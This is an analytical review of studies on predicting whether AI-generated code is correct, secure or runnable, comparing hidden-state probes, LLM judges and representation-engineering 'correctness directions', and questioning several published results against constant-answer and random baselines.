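Magicoder gained the most from AutoProbe, with F1 rising from 0.58 under OPENIA to 0.66. But Vu and colleagues also describe a pilot experiment that used OPENIA's design, a probe on the last token at the last layer. Trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, that probe reached 0.69 for Magicoder. The two OPENIA-style runs appear to use the same set-up, yet their scores differ by 0.11, which is more than AutoProbe's lead of 0.08.

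Vu and colleagues call AutoProbe model-agnostic because the method can be used with any open model, but a trained probe does not work well on models it wasn't trained on. On Code Llama-7B, the probe had an F1 of 0.77 when trained on that model's own hidden states and 0.52 when trained on those of two other models.

### Functions inside a larger project

In DevEval, a model has to write one function for an existing code repository. The prompt describes the function and shows the code above it in the same file. In one example, the function must report whether a value can be stored as JSON, a common data format. As printed by Bui and colleagues, the prompt shows two helper functions, `is_bool` and `is_collection`. DeepSeek Coder-6.7B's solution also calls `is_none`, `is_uuid` and several others. The solution can work only if the repository defines these functions somewhere, which a judge who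 sees just the prompt and the solution can't check.

Such calls are common in real projects. *DevEval* (2024) describes an earlier version of the benchmark, in which 28 per cent of the project code that the reference solutions depend on is in other files and another 31 per cent is elsewhere in the same file.

The table gives accuracy on DevEval. The majority share is here the accuracy of rejecting every solution, and it is taken from methods whose scores match those of a constant answer. No row matches exactly for DeepSeek Coder-1.3B, so its 0.87 is an estimate. Between 75 and 88 per cent of all DevEval solutions fail, depending on the model.

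| Author of the code | Majority share | Self-assessment | o4-mini | CodeT5+ | OPENIA | AutoProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder-1.3B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek Coder-6.7B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Code Llama-7B | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Code Llama-13B | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Magicoder-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
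| Code Gemma-7B | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

AutoProbe's accuracy averages 0.82 across the six models, compared with 0.80 for rejecting every program. It leads that baseline by 6 points for Magicoder, 4 for Code Llama-7B and 2 for DeepSeek Coder-6.7B, and has no lead for the other three. Its accuracy of 0.84 and F1 of 0.77 for Code Gemma are consistent with a probe that rejected almost every program.

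The large improvements in the two papers come from comparisons with self-assessment. Vu and colleagues report a gain of up to 111 per cent, from an average of 0.39 for self-assessment to 0.82 for AutoProbe. Bui and colleagues report a threefold gain in F1 for DeepSeek Coder-1.3B, from 0.27 to 0.83, but rejecting every program would have given an F1 of about 0.81.

Vu and colleagues also note that AutoProbe's accuracy rises by 21 per cent from standalone to repository code, while o4-mini's falls. They suggest that longer code produces more distinctive hidden states. A simpler explanation is that the majority share also rises, from an average of 0.64 on HumanEval to 0.80 on DevEval. The repository test was also easier for the probe because it trained on other DevEval solutions instead of a different benchmark.

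Accuracy understates how well o4-mini does here. For DeepSeek Coder-6.7B, we estimate from the published scores that o4-mini accepted about 60 per cent of the working programs and 26 per cent of the broken ones, while OPENIA accepted about 34 and 10 per cent. OPENIA has the higher accuracy because three quarters of the programs are broken, which favours a method that accepts fewer. It learned to accept fewer from its labels, which o4-mini did not have.

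Balanced accuracy is roughly 0.65 to 0.71 for o4-mini, 0.55 to 0.66 for OPENIA and 0.50 to 0.66 for AutoProbe. These estimates come from rounded scores and could be off by two or three points. Even so, neither probe is clearly ahead of o4-mini for any model, and for most models o4-mini is ahead.

Choosing the solution with the highest OPENIA score only slightly raised the share of DevEval tasks solved, from 26 to 28 per cent for DeepSeek Coder-6.7B, from 22 to 24 per cent for Code Llama-7B and from 24 to 27 per cent for Magicoder.

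### Whether missing files explain the fall

o4-mini is still much worse on DevEval than on HumanEval. Its accuracy drops from an average of 0.94 to 0.76, and for Code Llama-7B its balanced accuracy drops from about 0.97 to 0.67. Vu and colleagues attribute this to missing context. A judge that reasons about code needs to know what the code calls, and here it can't see the other files.

This is plausible, and the JSON example shows how it could happen, but nobody has tested it by giving o4-mini the missing files. Other evidence suggests that missing files are not the only cause. In Bui and colleagues' cross-task test, which uses only standalone functions with nothing missing, o4-mini's accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.86, still well below its HumanEval results. The models that reviewed SWE-bench Pro changes for Kaddour and colleagues could inspect the whole project, yet their estimates barely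 separated correct changes from incorrect ones.

Some of the DevEval labels may also be wrong. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) reports that 209 of the benchmark's 1,825 reference solutions failed their own tests in one test environment. If that happened in Vu and colleagues' environment, even correct solutions to those tasks would be labelled incorrect. They may have removed some of these tasks, since their counts for most models cover only 1,733. A judge has no way to predict such failures, but a probe might learn to recognise projects whose tests never run, because the tasks come from only 117 projects.

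The probes have no more information about the project than the judge does. Their hidden states come from a model given the same prompt, so they can't reflect what the other files contain unless the model memorized the project during training. Any accuracy a probe has above the majority share must come from other information, such as how hard the task looks.

### Judges that called every program secure

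For security, Vu and colleagues used 317 tasks from four benchmarks and again had each model write ten solutions. They counted a program as secure if neither Bandit nor CodeQL raised an alert. Both tools are static analysers, which search code for risky patterns without running it.

| Author of the code | Majority share | Self-assessment | o4-mini | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | OPENIA | AutoProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
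| DeepSeek Coder-1.3B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek Coder-6.7B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Code Llama-7B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Code Llama-13B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Magicoder-7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Code Gemma-7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

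Unlike on DevEval, the probes score far above the majority share, with AutoProbe 18 to 37 points above it. But the self-assessment results are again consistent with giving the same answer every time. The expected ranges below show what a constant answer would score, allowing for rounding in the published accuracy.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision: published | Precision: expected | F1: published | F1: expected |
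|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder-1.3B | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20–0.21 |
| DeepSeek Coder-6.7B | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.23–0.24 | 0.32 | 0.31–0.32 |
| Code Llama-7B | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.53–0.54 | 0.62 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Code Llama-13B | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40–0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49–0.51 |
| Magicoder-7B | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.26–0.27 | 0.35 | 0.34–0.35 |
| Code Gemma-7B | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.26–0.27 | 0.35 | 0.34–0.35 |

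All six rows fit this pattern. For the two DeepSeek and two Code Llama models, accuracy is closer to the share of their programs that the analysers passed than to the share they flagged, so these models probably answered "secure". For Magicoder and Code Gemma, the two shares are too similar to tell. Vu and colleagues blame overconfidence, and the probable "secure" answers mostly support that explanation, though unreadable replies are another possible cause.

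Vu and colleagues say that, for standalone tasks, they trained the probe on one benchmark and tested it on another. But giving the same answer for every program is right 38 per cent of the time for DeepSeek Coder-1.3B, which does not match the share of programs with either label in any one of the four benchmarks. The test set was probably drawn at random from all four combined. If so, the probe had trained on tasks of the same style, and perhaps on other solutions to the same tasks, so its scores would be higher than on new code.

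### Security, or the habits of two analysers

AutoProbe's accuracy of 0.82 to 0.91 measures how often it agrees with Bandit and CodeQL, so how well this figure reflects the code's security depends on how often those tools are right.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, manually checked a small sample of programs from a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned to write safer code. The published counts cover 21 vulnerable and 21 safe programs.

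| Evaluator | Vulnerable programs caught (of 21) | Safe programs flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, zero-shot | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, zero-shot | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL and Bandit together caught at most 5 of the 21 vulnerable programs, so at least 16 would count as secure under Vu and colleagues' rule. The zero-shot judges instead flagged vulnerabilities that did not exist. Llama 3.3-70B labeled every program vulnerable, and Qwen2.5-72B flagged a leak through logging in a program that did no logging. CodeQL and Qwen each classified 23 of the 42 programs correctly.

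*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using tests and attacks that do not depend on the analysers. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks, between 62 and 87 per cent of the working programs failed at least one security test. Bandit and a similar tool, Semgrep, flagged only 4 to 6 per cent of those insecure programs. On BaxBench, where the researchers attack a running web application, 39 per cent of the flagged applications by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash were exploitable, compared with 41 per cent of all its working applications, so an alert did not help predict whether an attack would succeed.

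The analysers flagged far more on RiskyPy, whose tasks were chosen because their solutions tend to trigger alerts. They caught 80 to 94 per cent of the insecure programs, but they also flagged most of the secure ones. (An LLM judge supplied these security labels. It agreed with two human experts on 85 per cent of the programs on which the experts agreed with each other.)

A probe that predicted Bandit's alerts perfectly would therefore miss almost all the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus. Unlike Bandit, CodeQL can follow data through a program. It was not part of that comparison, but Dai and colleagues' sample gives little reason to expect it to do much better. In one example in *PurpCode* (2025), CodeQL reported a trivial problem with a variable assignment and missed a flaw that could let a program use up its resources.

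The text classifiers' results also suggest that the probes learned the analysers' patterns. CodeBERT and CodeT5+ average 0.80 and 0.81 on security, slightly above OPENIA's 0.79, which makes sense if the label depends mainly on visible patterns. Bandit and Semgrep both have rules for calls such as `eval`, which executes text as code, and for `shell=True`, which passes a command to the operating system's shell. A classifier that detects such a call can predict the alert without determining whether an attacker could reach the call. AutoProbe's lead of 2 to 10 points over the better text classifier shows that the hidden states it uses help to predict alerts, but not that they help to find flaws.

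Code that does nothing can also pass a security analyser. Dai and colleagues show a response from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, written under a method meant to improve security, that contained only imports and a function header. Something similar may explain why 74 per cent of Code Llama-7B's programs count as secure in Vu and colleagues' data, but only 41 per cent of DeepSeek Coder-6.7B's do. Code Llama scores much lower on HumanEval, and some of its programs may count as secure because they are incomplete. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) avoids this problem by training probes to predict whether a program will be both functional and secure.

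Weak labels also make o4-mini's accuracy of 0.50 to 0.69 hard to interpret. For Code Llama-7B, o4-mini's scores imply that it called about two thirds of the programs insecure, while the analysers flagged about a quarter. Many of the extra warnings could be false alarms, like those of the judges in Dai and colleagues' sample. Others could be real flaws that Bandit and CodeQL missed, so that o4-mini's correct answers were counted as errors. Running attacks against a sample of the disputed programs would show which is more common.

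A more specific question might help the judge as well. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) describes one type of weakness to the model, gives examples of vulnerable and safe code, and asks whether a new program has that weakness. The prompt is no longer zero-shot, but it specifies what to look for. Adding the examples to the prompt also improved a linear probe on the hidden states.

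### Predicting whether the code runs

Vu and colleagues call their third property compilability. All the code in these tests is Python, and the label records whether the interpreter ran the program successfully. Python raises an error for a call to a missing helper function only when it reaches that call, so the label can depend on which lines ran.

Between 80 and 96 per cent of standalone solutions on HumanEval run, so a probe can improve only a little on always guessing that the code runs. AutoProbe's accuracy equals that of this guess for four of the six models. It is 6 points higher for Code Llama-13B and 10 points higher for Code Gemma. o4-mini does about as well as AutoProbe, with accuracies from 88 to 95 per cent.

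On DevEval, only 34 to 47 per cent of the solutions run, so always predicting failure would be right 60 per cent of the time on average. o4-mini's accuracy also averages 60 per cent, and AutoProbe's averages 67 per cent. Missing files are again a likely reason for o4-mini's poor result, since a program can fail because it lacks an import or a helper.

The self-assessments of standalone code contain an anomaly that the paper does not mention. The first two columns below are calculated from the paper's label counts for HumanEval.

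| Author and judge | Share that runs | Share that passes the functional tests | Accuracy of self-assessed compilability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder-1.3B | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek Coder-6.7B | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Code Llama-7B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Code Llama-13B | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Magicoder-7B | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Code Gemma-7B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The F1 scores of all six judges are consistent with each judge giving the same answer for every program. A judge that always said the code runs should have been right for 80 to 96 per cent of the programs, and a judge that always said it fails should have been right for 4 to 20 per cent. The published accuracies match neither. For five of the six judges, they equal the share of programs that pass the functional tests. The exception is DeepSeek Coder-6.7B, whose self-assessments of functional correctness also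 seemed to come from a slightly different test set, with a pass rate of about 75 per cent.

One possible cause is that Vu and colleagues scored these answers against the functional labels by mistake. If the judges answered "yes" every time, their average should be 0.89, not 0.54. The lead of o4-mini over self-assessment, which the paper reports as 69 per cent, would then shrink to about 2 points.

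Mixed-up labels would not explain everything. On DevEval, the self-assessments of compilability are also consistent with constant answers, but DeepSeek Coder-1.3B's accuracy of 0.48 is far from what either set of labels would give. In the functional test on HumanEval, Code Gemma's self-assessment has the same accuracy and F1 (0.39 and 0.22) as Code Llama-7B's in the compilability test, although 44 per cent of Code Gemma's programs pass. The match could be a coincidence or a row copied to the wrong place. Rescoring the judges' raw replies against both sets of labels would probably settle the question.

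## Picking the correct program out of four

OPENIA and AutoProbe classify one program at a time, so each needs a cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect". A developer choosing among several programs for the same task has an easier problem, because only the order of the scores matters. Ribeiro and Devanbu, with Claudio Spiess and Sarah Nadi, tested how well four open models can pick the correct program, in a study presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026. A correctness direction in a model's hidden states picked the correct program out of four about half the time. The model's stated confidence and P(True) mostly did little better than chance, and sometimes much worse. But every correct program was the benchmark's reference solution and every wrong one came from a language model, so the direction may partly detect where the code came from.

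### From pairs of programs to a direction

The method comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023), which applied it to concepts such as truthfulness. It starts with pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one not. Each program goes into a prompt that contains only the task and the code. The model processes the prompt without generating any text, and the experimenter records the hidden state of the last token at every layer.

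Real hidden states have thousands of numbers. The invented ones below have two.

| Task | Correct program | Incorrect program | Order of subtraction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 3) | (1, 1) | correct − incorrect | (4, 2) |
| B | (3, 6) | (1, 2) | correct − incorrect | (2, 4) |
| C | (6, 4) | (2, 2) | incorrect − correct | (−4, −2) |
| D | (4, 5) | (2, 1) | incorrect − correct | (−2, −4) |

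Next, centring subtracts the average difference from each difference. The average here is (0, 0), so nothing changes. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which the differences vary most. All four lie close to the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal, so the first principal component is (0.71, 0.71). It accounts for 90 per cent of the variation.

PCA could also return (−0.71, −0.71), which describes the same line, so the labels have to determine the sign. With (0.71, 0.71), the correct program scores higher in all four pairs, so the sign stays as it is.

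A new program's score is the dot product of its hidden state h with the direction v:

score = v · h

A program with the hidden state (5, 4) scores 0.71 × 5 + 0.71 × 4 = 6.4, and one with (1, 3) scores 2.8, so the method picks the first. The score has no natural cut-off, so it can be used to rank programs for the same task but not to tell whether any of them works.

Ribeiro and Devanbu repeat this at every layer and choose the layer whose direction most often ranks the correct program first on a separate set of validation pairs. For the final test, they also change the prompt so that it asks the model to consider the amount of correctness in the code and ends where the model would state that amount. They use the hidden state at that point as h.

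The order of subtraction matters because centring removes whatever all the differences share. If every difference in the table were correct minus incorrect, the average would be (3, 3). Subtracting it would remove the part that goes with correctness, leaving (1, −1) for A and C and (−1, 1) for B and D. The first principal component would then be (0.71, −0.71). The correct program would score higher along that direction for A and C but lower for B and D, which is no better than guessing. *Representation Engineering* alternates the order for some kinds of pairs. Ribeiro and Devanbu say only that they subtract one hidden state from the other.

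A simpler method avoids the problem by subtracting the average incorrect state from the average correct one. In the example, this gives (4.5, 4.5) − (1.5, 1.5) = (3, 3), which lies on the diagonal and already has the right sign. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods in a follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*.

The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) classifies PCA as unsupervised because the calculation uses no labels. Finding the direction still requires labels to pair the programs, choose its sign and select the layer, but far fewer than OPENIA needs.

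### How the four options were chosen

The test uses HumanEval and BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that call libraries such as numpy and pandas. The correct option is always the reference solution, and the three wrong options are failed attempts by language models. For HumanEval, three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 1B and Granite 3.3 2B) each wrote ten programs per task, and on 151 tasks at least three of the thirty programs failed. For BigCodeBench, Ribeiro and Devanbu took published attempts by Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and kept the 457 tasks that all three models had failed.

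The judges were four other models that had written none of the options: Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeLlama-7B and OpenCoder-8B. For each measure, the model's choice is the program with the highest score. "Likelihood" is the average log-probability of the program's tokens, and "seven levels" is verbalised confidence weighted by token probability. Only the order of the scores matters here, so poor calibration does no harm.

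Ribeiro and Devanbu fitted directions on three kinds of pairs:

- **The benchmark's own tasks.** A tenth of the tasks supplied the pairs for the direction and another tenth the pairs for choosing the layer. That is 15 and 15 for HumanEval, and 46 and 46 for BigCodeBench. The remaining 121 or 367 tasks formed the test, and the results are averages over ten such splits.
- **MBPP+.** Each pair consists of a reference solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4, with 24 pairs for the direction and 24 for the layer.
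- **Synthetic tasks.** Llama 3.2 11B invented 20 tasks and wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each. Five pairs determined the direction and five the layer.

The table gives the percentage of tasks for which each method picked the correct program.

| Benchmark and judge | Random | Likelihood | Seven levels | P(True) | Direction: own benchmark | Direction: MBPP+ | Direction: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
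| BigCodeBench: Mistral | 27.5 | 5.7 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 51.1 | 47.8 | 33.0 |
| BigCodeBench: Qwen | 27.5 | 5.0 | 38.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 | 40.2 | 12.2 |
| BigCodeBench: CodeLlama | 27.5 | 4.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 50.3 | 25.8 | 22.2 |
| BigCodeBench: OpenCoder | 27.5 | 6.4 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 56.3 | 29.5 | 30.5 |
| HumanEval: Mistral | 30.6 | 21.3 | 40.6 | 15.3 | 49.3 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| HumanEval: Qwen | 30.6 | 36.8 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 60.7 | 39.6 | 63.0 |
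| HumanEval: CodeLlama | 30.6 | 21.3 | 28.9 | 26.5 | 41.4 | 32.2 | 25.5 |
| HumanEval: OpenCoder | 30.6 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 9.9 | 44.0 | 35.1 | 47.8 |

With one correct option in four, random choice is right 25 per cent of the time on average. The published figures for random choice, 27.5 and 30.6 per cent, equal 101 of 367 and 37 of 121, so they probably come from a single random draw that happened to score above average.

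Directions fitted on the benchmark's own tasks beat every baseline for all four models by statistically significant margins. Ribeiro and Devanbu report gains over the best baseline of 13.3 to 28.8 points on BigCodeBench and 8.7 to 26.2 on HumanEval. The HumanEval figures come from the best of the three directions for each model. With only the directions fitted on HumanEval's own pairs, the gains are 7.5 to 23.9 points.

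### Scores far below chance

On HumanEval, Qwen's P(True) picked the correct program for 6.7 per cent of the tasks, or about 8 of 121. Random guessing would have been right about 30 times. Qwen's scores must therefore carry some information about the programs, but they tend to be higher for the incorrect ones.

Reversing the scores might not help much. A correct program that is almost never ranked first could still be second, third or last. If those three places were equally likely, it would be last for 31 per cent of the tasks, so choosing the lowest-scoring program would be only slightly better than the 25 per cent expected by chance.

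Weakness at judging code does not fully explain Qwen's low score here, since it solves about 85 per cent of these HumanEval tasks itself at the first attempt, and on BigCodeBench the same question led it to the correct program 41 per cent of the time. One possible cause is that the score is the plain probability of "True", ignoring the probability of "False". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "True" a probability of 0.3 and "False" 0.05 for a correct program, and 0.5 and 0.4 for a broken one, with the remaining probability going to other ways to begin a reply. The plain score is higher for the broken program, while the normalised version that Spiess and colleagues used is higher for the correct one, at 0.86 against 0.56. The seven-level measure also depends on the probability of particular words, which could explain why Qwen's score on it is just as low.

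The P(True) results for Mistral and CodeLlama on BigCodeBench also look odd. Both are exactly 23.7 per cent, with a published variation of 0.0 over the ten splits. Different models tested on changing sets of tasks should not agree so closely. Each model may have given all four programs the same score, in which case the choice would depend only on the order of the options, and both models could end up with the same result.

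Likelihood also scores far below chance on BigCodeBench, at about 5 per cent for every model. Ribeiro and Devanbu relate the difference between the benchmarks to their difficulty, but difficulty alone would lower a score only to chance, which is 25 per cent. Large language models wrote the three wrong options, and other language models probably assign such code a higher likelihood than the reference solution.

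### Directions that point the wrong way on new tasks

Directions fitted on other data did much worse. On BigCodeBench, the directions fitted on MBPP+ beat the random baseline for three models, but only Mistral's significantly beat all the baselines. On HumanEval, they beat the random baseline for all four models, but an untrained measure did slightly better for Mistral and OpenCoder.

The synthetic directions were erratic. For Qwen they scored 63.0 per cent on HumanEval, the best result in the table, but 12.2 per cent on BigCodeBench, about half the 25 per cent expected by chance. A signal that reflected only correctness could fall to chance on unfamiliar tasks, but it should not fall that far below it. The directions must also track something else, possibly length or coding style, that is associated with correct programs in HumanEval and wrong ones in BigCodeBench.

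Some of the loss comes from choosing the wrong layer. When the layer is chosen using the test answers, the MBPP+ directions reach 44 to 59 per cent on BigCodeBench, though these figures are too optimistic because they come from the best of many layers. The choice is unreliable even within HumanEval, where it is based on only 15 validation pairs. OpenCoder scored 44.0 per cent with the layer chosen this way and could have scored 56.5 per cent with the best one.

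### Reference solutions and model-written mistakes

In the four-choice test, a method can succeed by recognising the reference solution, without any information about correctness. In the original programs for `add_odds`, the reference is a single line that sums a list comprehension, while the broken version, written by a model, is a loop with a running total. The loop starts at the wrong position, but a method that favoured one-liners would pick the right program without detecting that fault. Ribeiro and colleagues note in the follow-up that a failed attempt can differ from the reference in its algorithm, structure and variable names as well as in its fault.

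The pairs used to fit the direction have the same imbalance, so the direction can reflect it. *Representation Engineering* reports that the method can work better when the two texts in a pair differ only in the target concept, but a reference solution and a model's failed attempt often differ in other ways too.

The likelihood results suggest that the difference in origin is easy to detect, at least on BigCodeBench. Likelihood doesn't judge correctness, yet it ranks another program above the reference solution 95 per cent of the time. A few labelled pairs would be enough to show that this ranking should be reversed. The direction gets this correction because labels fix its sign, but the likelihood baseline does not. Reversed likelihood would score about 32 per cent if the original ranking put the reference second, third and last equally often, and more if it usually put the reference last.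 Without the measured score for reversed likelihood, or for a text classifier trained on the same pairs, we can't tell how much of the direction's 50 to 56 per cent depends on hidden states.

Comparing the three kinds of fitting pairs gives a rough check on whether authorship matters. Both programs in each synthetic pair have the same author, so a direction fitted on these pairs can't learn to separate reference solutions from model-written code. On BigCodeBench, the synthetic directions average 24.5 per cent, which is about chance. Directions fitted on MBPP+ pairs, which do differ in authorship, average 36 per cent, and those fitted on BigCodeBench itself average 53 per cent. This order would be expected if authorship mattered a lot. On HumanEval, however, the synthetic directions average 44 per cent and the MBPP+ directions 37 per cent, so something other than authorship must help there.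 The synthetic pairs are a weak basis for either conclusion, because there are only five and their tasks are simple, which makes them more like HumanEval than BigCodeBench.

Ribeiro and Devanbu warn that the models that wrote the wrong options might share training data with the judges or make similar mistakes, and they used several models to reduce that risk. That warning does not address the authorship problem, which arises because the correct option always comes from a different source than the wrong ones. They also leave open whether the direction reflects the logic of the code or surface patterns that accompany correct code.

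### Ranking a model's own programs

In a second experiment, each model wrote ten programs for every test task and then ranked them. The model wrote both the correct and the wrong programs, so the ranking can't rely on who wrote them. The direction came from the first of the ten splits. The main score is the share of tasks for which the top-ranked program passed its tests.

The main competitor is RankEF, a ranker that needs no hidden states from the model that wrote the code. Ribeiro and Devanbu trained it themselves, starting from CodeT5+ and using 5,000 tasks with 100 programs each and feedback from running those programs.

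| Benchmark and model | Random | RankEF | Likelihood | P(True) | Seven levels | Direction: synthetic | Direction: own benchmark | Direction: MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval: Mistral | 38.0 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 26.4 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 35.5 |
| HumanEval: Qwen | 64.5 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 28.1 |
| HumanEval: CodeLlama | 35.5 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 35.5 | 30.6 |
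| HumanEval: OpenCoder | 76.9 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 63.6 | 64.5 | 80.2 | 63.6 | 70.2 |
| BigCodeBench: Mistral | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| BigCodeBench: Qwen | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| BigCodeBench: CodeLlama | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| BigCodeBench: OpenCoder | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 8.2 |

The synthetic directions did best overall. Across the four models, they put a working program first for 288 of 484 HumanEval tasks, compared with 274 for RankEF, 278 for likelihood and 260 for random choice. On BigCodeBench, they did so for 81 of 1,468 tasks, compared with 79 for RankEF, 65 for likelihood and 68 for random choice. Ribeiro and Devanbu say that only a few of the comparisons in this experiment were statistically significant. They also say that the direction outperforms RankEF for every model on HumanEval,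 but for CodeLlama it does so by only one task, and only if one picks the best of the three directions after seeing the results.

Qwen's self-assessment is again much worse than chance on HumanEval. Ranking the programs by its P(True) put a working one first for 26.4 per cent of the tasks, compared with 64.5 per cent for a random pick. Qwen wrote all the programs here, so a preference for model-written code can't fully explain its low score in the four-choice test.

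The advantage over RankEF is clearer in preparation time. RankEF took 162 hours on a GPU and 10 on a CPU to prepare, while fitting a direction and choosing its layer took under four seconds on average. Ranking the programs for one task then takes 0.4 seconds with the direction and 0.2 with RankEF, so RankEF would save time overall only after about three million tasks. A direction works only with the model it came from, but that model can use it to rank programs from any source, including closed models.

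### Gains over a single attempt

According to the paper's introduction, the best direction improves on a single attempt by an average of 21.3 per cent on HumanEval, compared with 17.7 for RankEF. For BigCodeBench, the figure is 51.1 per cent, compared with 32.5 for random selection. These averages don't match the results for the top-ranked program. On HumanEval, a single attempt solves 34.7 per cent of the tasks for Mistral, 85.1 for Qwen, 78.5 for OpenCoder and 41.3 for CodeLlama (calculated from the reported gains). Even with the best direction for each model, the average relative improvement over these figures is about 2 per cent. On BigCodeBench, single attempts by Qwen and OpenCoder solve 7.4 and 11.4 per cent of the tasks, more than the first choice of any ranking method.

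The single attempt uses a temperature of 0.2, which keeps the model close to its most probable output. The ten programs to be ranked use a temperature of 1, which makes them more varied but worse on average. For Qwen on HumanEval, a random pick from the ten scores about 20 points lower than a single attempt, and ranking by the direction only makes up that difference.

The larger gains appear when a task counts as solved if any of the top few programs works. With five programs, Mistral's HumanEval score rises to 64.5 per cent using the direction and 59.5 per cent using RankEF. At least one of the ten programs works for 67.8 per cent of the tasks, so no ranking could score higher. But five programs picked at random would also do well. They would include a working program 92 per cent of the time if three of the ten work, and half the time if only one does. The fair comparison is therefore with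 five random picks rather than a single attempt. Someone also still has to find out which of the five works.

### How much of the authorship problem remains

The BigCodeBench results strengthen the suspicion. Directions fitted on pairs from that benchmark chose the reference solution more than half the time in the four-choice test. But when they ranked a model's own programs, their first choice was right less often than a random pick for all four models (51 tasks in total, against 68). That shortfall could be chance, and for Qwen the same direction did better when more of its top choices were counted. Its top two included a working program for 10.1 per cent of the tasks, against 6.8 per cent for RankEF.

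OpenCoder wrote at least one working program for at least 21 per cent of the tasks, but its direction ranked a working program first for only 6.8 per cent, so a lack of working programs can't explain the poor first choices. A direction that mainly separates reference solutions from model-written code would produce this pattern. So would a direction that detects large faults, if the faults in a model's own ten attempts are more alike.

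The synthetic directions are the best evidence of a real correctness signal, because authorship doesn't differ within the pairs used to fit them or among the programs they rank. They beat random choice for three of the four models on each benchmark. Their lead is small, though, and Qwen accounts for 25 of the 28 extra HumanEval tasks. Likelihood alone recovers 19 of those 25, so many of Qwen's failed programs must be easy to spot as unusual text.

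Neither experiment supports a gain of 20 points or more in recognising correctness itself. A more direct test would have the same model write all four options, one that passes the tests and three that fail. For many HumanEval tasks, each model's ten programs already include such a set.

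## What the hidden-state signal depends on

A model's failed attempt differs from a reference solution in much more than the fault. To isolate the fault, Ribeiro and colleagues broke correct programs with one small edit each. In the same study, from August 2026, they also tested how much the earlier four-choice results depended on how Ribeiro and Devanbu had computed the correctness direction. They used the same four models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the same two benchmarks.

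### Twenty-four ways to compute a direction

Ribeiro and colleagues computed the direction either with PCA or by subtracting the average incorrect state from the average correct one. They took the hidden state either at the last token or as an average over the whole response. They also used three kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt contains only the task and the code, a "concept" prompt contains an instruction to consider the amount of correctness in the code, and a "function" prompt contains an instruction to write a correct or an incorrect implementation. The function prompt reveals the label, so they used it only for fitting. These choices make 24 combinations, which they tested with three sources of fitting pairs, two benchmarks and four models, producing 576 results.

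Subtracting the averages generally beat PCA on both benchmarks. No other choice was consistently better. The table shows how often the direction picked the correct program out of four. Each range covers the four models, using neutral prompts and subtracted averages.

| Hidden state used | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 71–77% | 50–64% |
| Last token | 48–54% | 65–75% |

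Which of the two options works better depends on the benchmark. Averaging the hidden states over every token may help on BigCodeBench because it captures more of the stylistic differences between reference solutions and model-written code.

The signal also depends on the prompt. On BigCodeBench, directions fitted with the concept prompt at the last token scored 63 to 69 per cent when the test used the same prompt, and 37 to 55 per cent when it used the neutral one. Even the way a script assembles the prompt seems to matter. Ribeiro and Devanbu's original method scored 50 to 56 per cent on BigCodeBench. Ribeiro and colleagues reproduced those figures, but the same method scored 40 to 43 per cent when they built the prompts from structured templates instead of joining the parts into one string.

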